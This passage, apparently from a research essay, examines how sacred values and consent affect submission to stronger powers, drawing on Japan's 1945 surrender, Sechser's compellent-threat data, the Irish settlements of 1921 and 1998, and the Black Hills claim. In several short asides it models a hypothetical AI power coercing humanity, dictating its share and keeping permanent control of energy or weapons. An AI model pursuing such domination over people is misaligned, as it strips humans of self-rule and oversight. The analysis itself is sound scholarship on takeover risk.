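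The Allies did not mention the emperor in the Potsdam Declaration. Japanese leaders spoke of protecting the *kokutai*, or national polity, a vague term for a political order centred on the emperor. Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki announced that Japan would ignore the declaration. Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo was privately more cautious and hoped that the Soviet Union, still neutral towards Japan, would help negotiate better terms.

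The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August. On 9 August the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria and the United States bombed Nagasaki. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) collects Japanese accounts of what the leadership did next. The army minister, Korechika Anami, and the chiefs of the army and navy staffs wanted at least four conditions for surrender, including that there be no occupation and that Japan disarm its own forces. Togo and his allies wanted only one, the preservation of the imperial house. The cabinet could act only unanimously, so Togo and his allies persuaded Emperor Hirohito to intervene. Late that night, in the palace bomb shelter, he chose the single condition.

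The wording changed at the same meeting. Togo had defined the *kokutai* narrowly, as the emperor and his household, which would have been compatible with a constitutional monarchy. The nationalist Kiichiro Hiranuma proposed a much broader version that protected the emperor's powers as a divinely descended ruler, and Hirohito accepted it. Japan and the United States then exchanged three messages:

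| Date | Message | The emperor's position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Japan accepts the Potsdam terms | On the understanding that they do not prejudice his "prerogatives" as "a Sovereign Ruler" |
| 11 August | The US secretary of state, James Byrnes, replies for the Allies | His authority, and the government's, "shall be subject to the Supreme Commander of the Allied powers"; the people will freely decide the form of government |
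| 14 August | Japan accepts | No condition; he will order his forces to lay down their arms |

Byrnes's reply neither accepted nor rejected Japan's condition. It put the emperor under an American general but left the throne's future to the Japanese people, so each side in Tokyo could interpret it in its own way. The U.S. State Department had sent the draft to China for approval with a note that an early reply would prevent further loss of life. Secretary of War Henry Stimson also wanted to move quickly, so that the United States could occupy Japan before the Soviet Union could claim a share in running it.

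The chiefs of staff told Hirohito that accepting the terms would "desecrate the emperor's dignity" and make Japan virtually a "slave nation". Hirohito rebuked them for jumping to conclusions. On 13 August Anami told the cabinet that Japan still had some power to fight, while Suzuki said the terms offered a "dim hope in the dark" of preserving the emperor. Hirohito again had to settle the matter. On 14 August he told his ministers to accept, saying that fighting on would reduce the nation to ashes. Army officers tried to seize the palace that night and failed. Anami, who had signed the decision along with the rest of the cabinet, killed himself the next morning.

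The Allies kept Hirohito on the throne and did not put him on trial. The constitution of 1947 made him a symbol of the state with no political power, so he lost the prerogatives that Japan had tried to protect on 10 August. The occupation ended in 1952.

### The bombs, the Soviet attack and the throne

Historians disagree about why Japan's leaders surrendered when they did. Sadao Asada and Richard Frank give most weight to the bombing of Hiroshima. They cite Togo's report to the cabinet on 7 August, in which he passed on American warnings of more atomic bombs, and the emperor's remark to him the next day that such a weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war. They also cite Koichi Kido, Hirohito's closest adviser, who recalled the emperor saying on 7 August that the war must end regardless of his own safety.

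Hasegawa (2007) argues in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* that the Soviet attack mattered more than the atomic bombs. On 7 August, after the cabinet meeting, Togo sent his ambassador in Moscow an urgent telegram telling him to find out at once whether the Soviet Union would mediate. In Hasegawa's view, Japan was therefore still following its old policy a day after Hiroshima, and had to abandon it only when the Soviet Union declared war. He thinks Kido's recollection is suspect because Kido was working after the war to present the emperor as a peacemaker. In late July, while American firebombs were killing thousands of people, Hirohito had worried above all about the safety of the sacred imperial treasures.

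Hasegawa also argues that the Soviet attack alone might have brought surrender before November, and that the bombs alone would not have. The telegram is good evidence of what Togo hoped for on 7 August but weaker evidence for that larger claim, since Moscow might have refused to mediate without attacking, and the government would then have had to reconsider with Hiroshima in mind. The two shocks came within three days of each other, and much of the testimony comes from people with reputations to protect. Frank has not changed his mind, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Rethink Soviet Role in Japan Defeat*, though he and Hasegawa both hold Hirohito and his government ultimately responsible.

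Their disagreement is compatible with a shared account of what the leaders valued. Hasegawa writes that they "were prepared to sacrifice the lives of millions more Japanese" for the *kokutai*. On his reading, the deaths at Hiroshima worried the emperor's circle mainly because so much destruction might provoke a revolt against the throne. Burr reports that the historian Herbert Bix also thinks Hirohito mainly wanted to save a throne with political power.

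A leader with this priority would have compared the throne's chance of surviving surrender with its chance of surviving more war. Suppose, for illustration, that in July he put the chance at 0.2 if Japan surrendered and 0.3 if it fought on, because he expected Soviet mediation or one last successful battle to improve the terms. He would have fought on. If by 14 August he put the chance at 0.1 with more fighting and still 0.2 with surrender, he would have surrendered, although the throne was as precious to him as before. In this way, a sacred value can first prolong a war and then help to end it. The bombs, the Soviet attack and the fear of revolt could all have lowered his estimate of the throne's chance of surviving more war, while Byrnes's reply may have kept his estimate of its chance of surviving surrender from falling.

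The Allies might have ended the war sooner by giving Japan's leaders more reason to expect that the throne would survive surrender. Stimson had wanted the Potsdam Declaration to promise a constitutional monarchy. Hasegawa thinks that this promise, together with Stalin's signature, might have brought an earlier surrender, possibly without the atomic bombs. But a constitutional monarchy was less than Hiranuma's formula, and the officers who objected to Byrnes's reply might have objected to it too. Burr notes that Hasegawa, Frank and the historian Barton Bernstein all read the Japanese messages that American codebreakers intercepted in late July as evidence that Japan was far from ready to surrender.

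Hirohito's role was unusual because he was both the person his officials most wanted to protect and the only one who could overrule them. When army leaders objected that surrender would dishonour the emperor, he could answer them himself. The Allies then relied on his orders to make the armed forces stop fighting. His authority resembled that of the clerics who helped to settle disputes over holy places, but was greater.

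### How often threats work against weaker states

Finland's refusal was not unusual. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it did not. It leaves out demands without an explicit threat, demands to accept what the challenger had already seized, and threats between states already at war. The data therefore include Stalin's threats to Finland and the three Baltic states but omit the Potsdam Declaration.

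The targets complied fully in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41.4%. Challengers that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded less often than those that spent less:

| Challenger | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more than the target | 163 | 59 (36.2%) |
| Spent less than the target | 47 | 28 (59.6%) |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 6 (18.2%) |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 81 (45.8%) |
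| Made a show of force | 162 | 81 (50.0%) |
| Made no show of force | 48 | 6 (12.5%) |

These figures do not prove that strength makes threats fail. Sechser presents them as simple comparisons that do not account for other differences between the cases. For example, a weaker state that threatens a stronger one has probably chosen its moment carefully and may ask for little. He also counts partial compliance as failure, which makes threats look less effective than they were. Most of the demands involved territory and many involved policy. Only 23 cases included a demand for a change of leaders or regime, which comes closest to asking a state to give up its independence.

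Sechser offers two explanations of why strong challengers fail, and neither depends on sacred values. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, he argues that strength encourages a state to demand more and accept a higher risk of refusal. A challenger that knows its target is determined has reason to ask for less, so threats can succeed more often against determined targets. Stalin did not expect the Finns to fight, and he barely reduced his demands.

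The other explanation, which Sechser (2010) argues for in *Goliath's Curse*, is that a state that gives in gets a reputation for giving in, which may invite further demands. This reputation does more harm when the challenger is strong, because a strong state is better able to come back for more. A challenger that understood this could compensate with a side payment or a smaller demand, but strong challengers tend to underestimate the harm and so offer too little.

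The running example can show how this works. Suppose that an AI power offers humans a share of 0.15, which is well above the 0.08 that war is worth to them. Accepting would mean handing over some means of defence, so that their chance of winning a later war would fall from 0.1 to 0.02. War would then be worth only 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, and the AI power could push them down to about that share. If q is the chance that it would do so, and we ignore what humans enjoy in the meantime, accepting is worth

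0.15(1 − q) + 0.016q.

This is less than 0.08 when q is above about 0.52, so humans who thought a further demand slightly more likely than not would refuse a deal that looked nearly twice as good as war. If the AI power offered 0.28, the most it would concede, they would refuse only if q were above about 0.76.

A richer offer helps, but a believable promise would help more. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) point out that to coerce a target, the stronger side must convince it that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will not. Greater power makes the threat easier to believe and the assurance harder, so they conclude that powerful states need a reputation for restraint. They tested the argument by surveying Americans about an imaginary dispute with China. A newly powerful AI system might have no record of restraint, and its conduct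 while it was weak would be little evidence of what it would do once it was strong.

### Fear of the next demand, or something sacred?

As in Ukraine, a state may refuse because it fears further demands or because the demand violates a sacred value, and Sechser's data cannot separate the two. He mentions other scholars' explanations for why it is hard to make such threats succeed, including fear of further predation, the humiliation of giving in, and a general tendency to resist losses. *Coercion, Survival, and War* adds that some demands are too severe for a weak state to accept. A demand can be too severe because it would leave the state defenceless or violate something sacred, and often it would do both.

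The three wartime cases give some clues about why people refuse to submit, because people who fear the next demand should care most about keeping the means to defend themselves, while people with a sacred value should care most about what they have to affirm.

Fear of further demands explains Finland's refusal in 1939 better than sacred values do. Finnish negotiators haggled over islands and most resisted the concessions that would have made the country harder to defend. They turned down Stalin's offer of land, but they had an obvious strategic reason not to trade a fortified frontier for forest. Patriotism must have made Finns readier to fight, but it does not explain why their government would give up one part of the homeland and not another.

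Denmark in 1940 shows the limits of this motive. Danish ministers had as much reason as the Finns to expect further demands, and those demands came. But refusing one demand protects a state from the next only if the state can inflict significant losses on the challenger, and Denmark could not. If many humans came to believe they were in the same position, they might submit to an AI power they did not trust at all. The refusal of 1943 looks more like the defence of a sacred value, since the ministers gave up their remaining power to avoid being responsible for executing Danes.

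The sacred-values explanation fits Japan best, though fear of later demands probably strengthened those values. Anami's group did not want foreign troops in Japan or foreign officers disarming Japanese soldiers. These conditions would have protected the army's pride, but also left Japan able to resist if the Allies later moved against the throne. Hirohito gave them up and kept only the condition about his own position. When Byrnes declined to grant it, Hirohito accepted a promise that the Japanese people would choose their own government, and trusted them to keep an emperor.

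## Ireland, 1921 and 1998: sovereignty refused, split and redefined

In December 1921, Irish delegates signed a treaty in London that gave most of Ireland its own government under the British Crown. A narrow majority of the Irish parliament accepted it, but nobody in Dublin had Hirohito's power to end an argument about whether to submit, and the treaty's opponents fought a civil war against its supporters. In 1998, after thirty years of violence over who should rule Northern Ireland, voters on both sides of the border approved an agreement that has largely held.

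### Dominion status or immediate war

In 1918 the separatist party Sinn Féin won most of Ireland's seats in the British parliament. Its members stayed in Dublin, formed a parliament called Dáil Éireann and declared a republic. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought British forces from 1919 until a truce in July 1921, but had not beaten them. Arthur Griffith, who led the delegation to the peace talks, admitted afterwards that his side could "barely hold" its position.

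The treaty was a mild form of subordinate settlement. Its first article, reproduced in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy's *Final text of the Articles of Agreement for a Treaty* (1921), gave Ireland the same constitutional status in the British Empire as Canada or Australia, with its own parliament and a government responsible to it. British troops would leave, though the navy would keep the use of several ports. Northern Ireland, which already had a devolved parliament, could opt out of the new Irish Free State, and did. The Free State would not be a republic, and members of its parliament would have to swear allegiance to its constitution and promise, in the words The Spectator printed, to be "faithful to H.M. King George V".

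The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, threatened immediate war if the Irish delegates did not sign the Treaty. *Explore the Treaty debates*, the Irish parliament's day-by-day account, records the delegates' different accounts of why they signed. Robert Barton said he would have preferred war but dared not take responsibility for it. George Gavan Duffy said the threat had extorted his signature, while Eamonn Duggan said he had signed freely.

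### An oath and the name of a republic

The Irish cabinet backed the treaty by four votes to three, according to UCD's *Divisions in the Dail were a portent of the darkest days* (2022). Griffith and Michael Collins, a leader of the IRA's campaign, voted for it, and the president, Éamon de Valera, voted against it. The Dáil then debated it from 14 December to 7 January, with a break for Christmas.

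Deputies spent little of that time on partition. Coakley (2017), in *Resolving international border disputes*, explains that nationalist leaders expected a boundary commission to move large areas of the north into the Free State, which may partly explain why. The commission proposed only minor changes, and the border stayed where it was. Connell counts partition, dominion status and the lack of a republic among the matters in dispute but considers the oath the main one.

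The gap in wording was small. De Valera had drafted an alternative, which deputies called Document No. 2, and The Spectator (1921) printed its oath during the debate:

| | The treaty | De Valera's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland's position | A dominion within the Empire | A state outside the Empire but associated with it |
| Allegiance | To the constitution of the Irish Free State | To the constitution of Ireland and the treaty of association |
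| The King | Members promise to be faithful to him | Members recognise him as head of the association |

Many supporters of the treaty thought these differences trivial. The IRA commander Seán MacEoin told the Dáil that "symbols, recognitions, shadows, have very little meaning" to him, and that he wanted the British army gone and an Irish army in its place. Griffith said he would not sacrifice his country "for a form of government". He said he would call the Irish people fools if they chose to fight for the name of a republic when they had everything else, though he would follow in the ranks.

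Harry Boland, who had represented the republic in the United States, replied that liberty "can't be bartered for trade". Boland was describing a taboo trade-off, but some of the objections were more practical. De Valera argued that Irish ministers would be the King's ministers and Irish soldiers the King's soldiers, and that if the two countries disagreed about what the treaty meant, everyone knew Britain would get its way. He saw the treaty as an insult, but he also feared that Britain would make further demands later.

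De Valera's clearest argument concerned consent. He recalled that British warders had once let him and other prisoners out of their cells into a hall, and that the prisoners had gone without conceding that anyone had the right to imprison them. If Britain had simply passed a law giving Ireland limited self-government, he said, he would not have told people to refuse it, but he would not sign an agreement to it. *Debate on the Treaty between Great Britain and Ireland*, published in full by Corpus of Electronic Texts, shows Boland taking the same view on the last day. He told deputies that the nation would survive whatever followed a rejection of the Treaty, because "it can only be killed by the vote of its own representatives".

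This is almost exactly the value placed on consent in the bargaining model. De Valera did not reject the Crown absolutely, since his own draft included the King.

Opponents also denied that a threatened people could consent. De Valera predicted that the nation would not respect a document signed under duress. When Griffith appealed to the will of the people, Mary MacSwiney, whose brother had died on hunger strike in a British prison, answered that "it is the fear of the Irish people". Any subordinate settlement is open to this objection, because the weaker side accepts the terms only to avoid something worse.

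Deputies also disagreed about the odds in a new war. MacEoin thought England would "wipe all out". Cathal Brugha, the minister for defence, insisted the army could fight on. Boland said Britain was too busy in Egypt and India to make war on Ireland, so his vote against the treaty is weak evidence that he would have accepted a hopeless war. Most of the military men who spoke wanted to approve the treaty. All six women deputies voted against it, and several of them had lost close relatives in the struggle. Margaret Pearse, whose two sons the British had executed in 1916, said their ghosts would haunt her if she voted for it.

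### A majority that accepted and a minority that fought

The Dáil approved the treaty on 7 January 1922 by 64 votes to 57. It would have failed if four deputies had changed sides. At least one deputy, O'Rourke, opposed the treaty but voted for it because he thought another war would be worse, according to WordDisk's *Anglo Irish Treaty Dáil vote*. Dorney's *The Treaty Debates* describes how De Valera lost the presidency two days later by two votes and led his followers out of the chamber. In the general election that June, his side won only 36 of 128 seats.

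The symbols mattered to Britain as well. Between the vote and the fighting, Collins tried to win back his opponents with a draft constitution that left out the oath and most of the King's role, but the British government made him put them back. By then, anti-treaty IRA men had occupied the Four Courts, the centre of the Irish legal system in Dublin. After two IRA men shot dead a retired British field marshal in London, Lloyd George's government pressed Collins to clear the building and lent him guns. His troops opened fire on 28 June 1922.

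Andy Bielenberg and John Dorney made the first systematic count of the dead. They found 1,426 deaths in the Free State between that day and 24 May 1923, according to The Irish Times' *How many people died violent deaths in the Irish Civil War?* (2024). Another 59 people died in communal violence in Northern Ireland. University College Cork's *Civilian Fatalities 1922-23* counts 371 civilians among the total, or a quarter.

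Very few of those killed in the Irish Civil War were British, although the war was fought over terms Britain had set. Dorney's *Civil War Fatalities in Dublin* counts 260 deaths in the city and county, including four British servicemen. The new National Army lost nearly a third more men than the anti-treaty IRA, but History Ireland's *How many died in the Irish Civil War?* adds that nearly half of the anti-treaty dead were prisoners whom the government's side executed or killed in custody. In the summer of 1922, National Army soldiers fatally shot Boland, who had told the Dáil that there could be no war in Ireland. Brugha was already dead by then, and anti-treaty fighters killed Collins in August.

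The model in an earlier section has a single human party that either consents or does not. In Ireland in 1922, a majority consented on behalf of everyone. Suppose, in the running example, that an AI power offers humans a share of 0.18, when war is worth 0.08 to them. Most people lose 0.05 by agreeing to give up sovereignty, so a signed settlement is worth 0.13 to them and they accept. A minority lose 0.3, so the same settlement is worth −0.12 to them. If the AI power had imposed those terms without asking, the minority would have had 0.18 and put up with it. Once a government has signed in their name, they would rather fight, even if fighting is worth 0 to them, provided they think resisting frees them from the consent others gave.

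People who reject a subordinate settlement also have a reason to attack the government that signed it before they attack the stronger power. The anti-treaty side in Ireland believed that the republic still existed and that Collins's government had usurped it. But they could also hope to win, since the government was new and its army badly trained. If the government had been stronger, fewer of them might have fought.

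The civil war ended without a peace agreement. In May 1923 the anti-treaty commander, Frank Aiken, ordered his men to dump their arms. They hid their weapons and went home without conceding that the other side was legitimate.

Collins had argued that the treaty gave Ireland "the freedom to achieve" full freedom, and later events proved him right. De Valera entered the Free State parliament in 1927, signing the oath book while calling the oath an empty formula. He took office in 1932 and abolished the oath the next year. Britain gave up the naval ports in 1938, and the state formally became a republic in 1949. Britain imposed tariffs during a dispute over land payments in the 1930s, but it did not send troops. The deputies of 1922 could not have known how events would turn out, and Ireland owed much of its progress to the decline of British power.

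### The Agreement of 1998

The border remained after the oath was abolished. De Valera's constitution of 1937 claimed the whole island as the national territory, but Northern Ireland's Protestant majority wanted to stay in the United Kingdom. From 1968 unionist and republican armed groups, the police and the British army fought in the Troubles, a conflict that killed more than 3,500 people. The British and Irish governments and most of Northern Ireland's parties reached the Good Friday Agreement, also called the Belfast Agreement, on 10 April 1998.

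The negotiators did not decide which state ought to own Northern Ireland. They agreed on how its ownership could change, and rewrote both states' law to match:

| | Before | Under the Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Irish constitution | The national territory is the whole island | A united Ireland can come only by peaceful means, with the consent of majorities in both parts |
| British law | An Act of 1920 asserts the UK parliament's supreme authority over Northern Ireland | Parliament repeals it; Northern Ireland stays in the UK unless a majority there votes for a united Ireland |
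| Identity | People live under rival national claims | People in Northern Ireland may be Irish, British or both, and may hold either citizenship or both |
| Government | Mostly direct rule from London since 1972 | Unionists and nationalists share power in Belfast, with a council linking Belfast to Dublin and others linking Britain and Ireland |

Under the principle of consent, republicans could treat British rule as temporary, since a vote might end it, and unionists could treat it as secure as long as they were the majority. The Royal Irish Academy's *The Good Friday Agreement and a united Ireland* explains that the Agreement accepted Northern Ireland as legitimately part of the UK without ruling on whether partition had been legitimate. Sinn Féin, which still treated the 1918 election as the only valid act of Irish self-determination, never clearly endorsed this position but did not let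 the issue prevent a deal.

The arrangement partly resembles the lottery that Powell proposed for indivisible prizes, because both sides agree to a procedure without knowing who will win. A border poll is easier to accept than a lottery because its result depends on what people want, and the losers can campaign for another poll after seven years.

Voters approved the Agreement on 22 May 1998. In Northern Ireland 71% voted yes, on a turnout of 81%. In the Republic 94% voted yes to the change in the constitution, on a turnout of 56%. Nationalists in the north were overwhelmingly in favour, while unionists were divided. Coakley notes that a further agreement in 2006 satisfied most of the unionist objectors.

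Voters in the Republic gave up its claim to the whole island, a symbolic concession much like those that softened absolutists in the experiments in the West Bank and Gaza. The change took effect only when the new institutions did, in December 1999, so the Republic could not lose its claim and get nothing in return.

The concession may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it seemed. Coakley writes that Irish ministers were alarmed in 1974 and 1975, when Britain appeared to be considering withdrawal from Northern Ireland, which the foreign minister thought would be a "disaster". Taking over the British subsidy would have heavily burdened the Irish budget, and loyalist bombers had already killed 33 people in the Republic in a single day. Irish leaders had for years called unity a sacred aim while hoping not to achieve it soon.

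A minority also refused the 1998 settlement. In August, after both referendums had passed, a republican splinter group bombed the town of Omagh and killed 29 people (Craig, *…for peace comes dropping slow*). But there was no second civil war. In 1922 the dissenters had included nearly half of the Dáil and much of the IRA, whereas in 1998 the IRA's leaders supported the settlement and there were few dissidents.

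### How claims harden

The political scientist Stacie Goddard offers an explanation for both 1921 and 1998. In *Uncommon Ground* (2006) she argues that territory becomes indivisible through the way politicians justify their claims to it. Fearon and Powell, by contrast, doubt that issues are really indivisible, and Hassner finds indivisibility in the nature of holy places.

Politicians justify their claims in ways meant to win support at home or put pressure on the other side, usually without intending to start a war. Some audiences accept a given justification and others reject it, and the politician comes to depend on the coalition that accepts it. A leader who has told supporters that the whole island belongs to one nation by right cannot accept part of it without seeming to betray them, and cannot treat the opponent's claim as legitimate. When leaders on both sides have done this, neither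 can defend any compromise in public. Goddard (2009), in *Constructing Indivisibility*, rejects the view that ethnic or religious attachment is enough to produce this situation, because politicians can use the same identity to support very different demands.

Irish history before the treaty gives her some support. In *Ulster Will Fight* (2010), a chapter of the same book, she points out that all sides in the nineteenth century accepted shared sovereignty as a legitimate solution. Irish nationalists could describe themselves as both a separate nation and subjects of the Empire. But between 1912 and 1921, British Conservatives insisted on excluding the north from any self-governing Ireland, and Irish parties came to reject all allegiance to the Crown.

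Boland described this process from his own experience. At an election meeting, a clergyman had urged people to vote for "Harry Boland and the Irish Republic" because they would then get a good Home Rule Bill, meaning limited self-government under the Crown. The clergyman was treating the republic as an opening bid, and Boland got up at once to contradict him. Three years later de Valera asked the Dáil whether the Irish people had thought their deputies were liars when they promised to uphold the republic.

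But Griffith and Collins had made the same promises and sworn the same oath to the republic, and they still voted for the treaty. Public commitments made compromise harder but not impossible. The British executions after the Easter Rising of 1916, the threat of conscription in 1918 and the war itself also hardened Irish opinion. Politicians' words may have mattered less than what people had seen British soldiers do.

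### New words or exhaustion?

Goddard explains 1998 by the reverse process. In *Brokering Peace* she argues that the Agreement succeeded because some negotiators were brokers, people with ties to several camps who could present one settlement as consistent with the principles of each. John Hume, who led the main moderate nationalist party, seems to have been one. He had held talks with Sinn Féin's leader, Gerry Adams, since 1988 and was also trusted in Dublin and London.

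The rival view is that the two sides had worn each other out. The IRA could not drive the British out, the army could not eliminate the IRA, and both knew it by the time the IRA declared a ceasefire in 1994. On this account, the clever wording only gave the leaders a respectable way to stop. *The Good Friday Agreement Ending War and Ending Conflict in Northern Ireland* (2019) observes that participants and scholars have credited a wide range of factors, so neither explanation is the only one with support.

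The best evidence for exhaustion is that much of the 1998 agreement's wording was old. In the Sunningdale Agreement of 1973, the British and Irish governments had already adopted the principle of consent, power-sharing and a council linking north and south. A unionist general strike brought that agreement down in May 1974, while the IRA was still fighting. Seamus Mallon, Hume's deputy, called the 1998 deal "Sunningdale for slow learners". If similar terms failed in 1974 and succeeded in 1998, something else had changed, and twenty-four more years of killing is an obvious candidate.

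Exhaustion cannot easily explain why agreement came in 1998 and not ten years earlier, because the killing had peaked in 1972 and neither side had come close to winning for most of the period since. It also doesn't explain the split in 1922. Both camps in the Dáil had lived through the same war, and Griffith and de Valera both described a country that was tired of it. War-weariness helps explain why a majority accepted the treaty, but a large minority that was just as tired went back to war over an oath.

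Goddard's claim that interests did not change is also too strong, at least for the Republic, where leaders had learned during the 1970s what burdens unity might bring. Exhaustion probably made the parties willing to look for terms, and the wording determined whether their supporters could accept them. Comparing Ireland in 1921 and 1998 cannot show how much exhaustion and wording each contributed. A better test would compare many stalemated conflicts, some with brokers and some without.

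In 1998, republicans accepted the rule of a state that was prepared to leave, a condition that would be difficult to reproduce with an AI power. Britain had said in 1973 that it would help bring about Irish unity if a majority in Northern Ireland wanted it, and Coakley suggests many in Britain saw the territory as a remnant of empire they could comfortably part with. An AI power that wanted permanent control over energy or weapons could hardly offer humans a vote to take it back.

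The people who would find the principle of consent hardest to honour have also not yet had to honour it. Coakley reports surveys from 1998 to 2014 in which an average of 3% of Catholics who opposed the union with Britain said they would find it almost impossible to accept if a majority never voted for Irish unity. Among Protestants who opposed unity, 22% said the same about a majority vote in favour of it. Murray and O'Donoghue, in *Life after Brexit*, warn that without advance planning, voters could be rushed into a border poll with no agreed process for what would follow. If a majority voted for unity, unionists would have to decide whether they had agreed to accept any result or only the one they expected.

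## The Black Hills: a payment refused without a war

Much of the IRA backed the Irish deputies who rejected the 1921 treaty, and many of the deputies fought. The Sioux nations of the northern Great Plains have refused a settlement with the United States since 1980, a payment for the Black Hills of South Dakota, but have not gone to war over it. Sioux is the usual English name for the Lakota, Dakota and Nakota peoples, who together call themselves the Oceti Sakowin. Their creation stories describe the Black Hills as the centre of the universe.

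### The treaty, the gold and the rations

The United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux in the Treaty of Fort Laramie, which in April 1868 ended a war that had gone well for the Sioux. In 1866 and 1867, Lakota fighters under Red Cloud had resisted settlers moving into their territory. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the United States set aside a reservation that included the Hills for the Sioux's "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". In return, the Sioux gave up other territory and stopped opposing railways and army posts outside the reservation. Any later sale of reservation land would require the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men.

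In 1874 an army expedition under George Armstrong Custer found gold in the Hills. The army kept some prospectors out at first, but in November 1875 President Ulysses Grant secretly decided to end this. That year the government also tried to buy the land, offering $6 million, or $400,000 a year in rent. The Sioux leaders, who knew about the gold, would not sell for less than $70 million, and the talks failed.

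The leaders named a price, which complicates the later claim that the Hills were never for sale. They asked for about four times the value that the courts later assigned to the land, so they may have meant it as a refusal, but they may also have been bargaining.

That winter the government ordered Sioux hunters to return to the reservation by the end of January. The weather made this impossible, and the government sent the army after them. The Sioux and their allies defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876 but lost the war. The army took weapons and horses from those who surrendered, which left them dependent on government food.

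In August Congress cut off money for that food unless the Sioux gave up the Hills. A commission brought the chiefs a finished text that promised rations for as long as the Sioux needed them. About 10% of the adult men signed, far short of the required three-quarters, but Congress made the "agreement" law anyway in February 1877. The government had wanted Sioux consent enough to withhold food for it, but took the land without it.

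### An award that nobody collected

For the next 43 years the Sioux had no court in which to bring their claim. Congress opened one to them in 1920, and they sued for compensation in 1923 and lost in 1942. Congress created a commission for Indian claims in 1946, which first ruled against them and then, in 1974, for them. Another court held that the 1942 defeat barred the part of the claim that would earn interest, but Congress waived that defence by law in 1978. The Supreme Court upheld the award in 1980.

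The justices did not rule that the Sioux still owned the Hills. They held that Congress had taken the land in 1877 by eminent domain, the power of a government to take property against the owner's will if it pays a fair price. The government therefore owed the price, with interest at 5% a year since 1877. The land was worth $17.1 million in 1877, and the courts added $450,000 for gold that trespassing prospectors had removed. Simple interest on $17.1 million for a little over 103 years comes to about $88 million:

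17.1 × 0.05 × 103.4 ≈ 88.4

*Sioux Nation refuses payout for stolen land* (Giago, 2022) gives the total award as $105,994,430.52. At compound interest the principal would have grown to about $2.65 billion, so someone who cared only about money could also have called the award too small.

The Oglala Sioux, who live on the Pine Ridge Reservation, went to court in 1980 to stop the payment. Their lawyer, Mario Gonzalez, had no time to consult the other tribes, but their governments have also refused the payment. The Interior Department holds the money in trust and invests it.

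Nobody outside the government and the tribes can say exactly how much the fund now holds. Schafer, a reporter for the Indigenous news outlet ICT, put it at more than $2 billion in November 2024. Nauman, in *Black Hills still not for sale*, reported in 2025 only that people speculated it was over $1 billion. Some published totals also include a separate award of about $40 million for land farther east.

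If 100,000 people, a round number chosen for illustration, shared $2 billion equally, each would receive $20,000. That is much more than the roughly $140 a year per Israeli in the experiments with settlers, and the Sioux could actually collect it. They also need it more. PBS's *Why the Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion* (2011) reported unemployment above 80% at Pine Ridge and life expectancy close to Haiti's. Those figures are old, but Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* still describes the Sioux as some of the poorest people in the country.

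### Why the tribal governments refuse

After a CNN journalist asked for the fund's balance, Frank Star Comes Out, the Oglala president, told Nauman that "we will never sell out our holy lands" for money. He called the request "an underhanded way" to get the tribe to "implicitly accept" the award. He objects to anything that might count as agreement, even though the United States has held the land since 1877 and the money would not change who controls it today. His position is very close to treating consent itself as a value.

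The Lakota also have a practical reason to refuse the money. Gonzalez says that accepting it could forfeit all their claims to the Hills, according to SDPB (2022), South Dakota's public broadcaster. Someone who wanted the land back and thought there was some chance of getting it might refuse the money for this reason alone. The tribes' history gives this practical explanation some support, since they asked for compensation for decades after 1877 and sued for money in 1923. But the courts could award only money, so the suit shows little about whether the Sioux would have preferred the land.

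Congress could separate the two motives by offering the money with a binding guarantee that the tribes would give up no claim by taking it. People who refuse in order to protect their chance of recovering the land should then accept. Those who still refuse either think no payment for the Hills is acceptable or distrust the guarantee, which would be understandable given what happened to the treaty of 1868.

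Some tribal members want the money. Nineteen people from eight Sioux tribes sued in 2009 to make the government pay it out, and their lawyer told the Associated Press that the Hills were "never" going to come back. The Rosebud Sioux Tribe joined the case to oppose them, arguing that taking the money would endanger the return of the land. A federal court dismissed the suit in 2011 (Red Lodge, 2011, *Lawsuit over Black Hills trust fund dismissed*).

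We can't tell from nineteen plaintiffs how many others agree with them. The Oglala government seems to think the number could grow. One of its reasons for keeping the balance secret was that publishing it would help individuals "to put pressure on the tribes" to distribute the money. A large figure might backfire among absolutists, but the tribe's lawyers expected it to tempt at least some members.

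Tribal governments refuse the money for members who disagree about it, much as the Dáil accepted a settlement for a divided public. Members who want the money cannot collect a share, because the award belongs to the tribes as a whole and only an act of Congress could distribute it over the tribes' refusal. A poll of members would show how much of the refusal rests on widely shared values and how much on this rule.

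### Land instead of money

The tribes have supported several proposals to return part of the Hills. In 1987 Senator Bill Bradley of New Jersey introduced a bill to return 1.3 million acres. It failed amid quarrels among the parties involved, according to Interested Party's blog post *He Sapa Restoration Act could be introduced next year* (2024). In 2020 the editors of a Native newspaper asked Deb Haaland, then a member of Congress, to consider a similar bill.

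In November 2024 representatives of several tribes met to discuss a draft called the He Sapa Restoration Act, after the Lakota name for the Hills. Schafer reports that the act would return federal land, leave private owners alone and give up no treaty claims. Under an earlier plan, tribes would have managed the Hills jointly with the government. Mark Tilsen, one of the organisers, had hoped that this would bring "control of the Black Hills in all but name", but elders rejected it as not enough.

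By June 2026 all nine tribes in South Dakota had passed resolutions in favour of developing such a bill, which could cover roughly 1.2 million acres, according to Native News Online. NDN Collective's *All Nine South Dakota Tribes Pass Resolutions Supporting Developing Legislation* explains that the draft leaves private land and the treaty claims untouched. Meanwhile, Madonna Thunder Hawk, a Cheyenne River Sioux elder, repeated that "the Black Hills are not for sale".

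Most of the tribes' leaders can therefore accept a share of the Hills, as long as they do not have to renounce the rest. This fits Sosis's observation that believers can divide sacred ground while still thinking of it as whole. But Philimon Two Eagle, who directs the Sicangu Treaty Council, opposed the draft in 2024 because he expected Congress to rewrite it and weaken the treaties. He wanted the settlers to leave.

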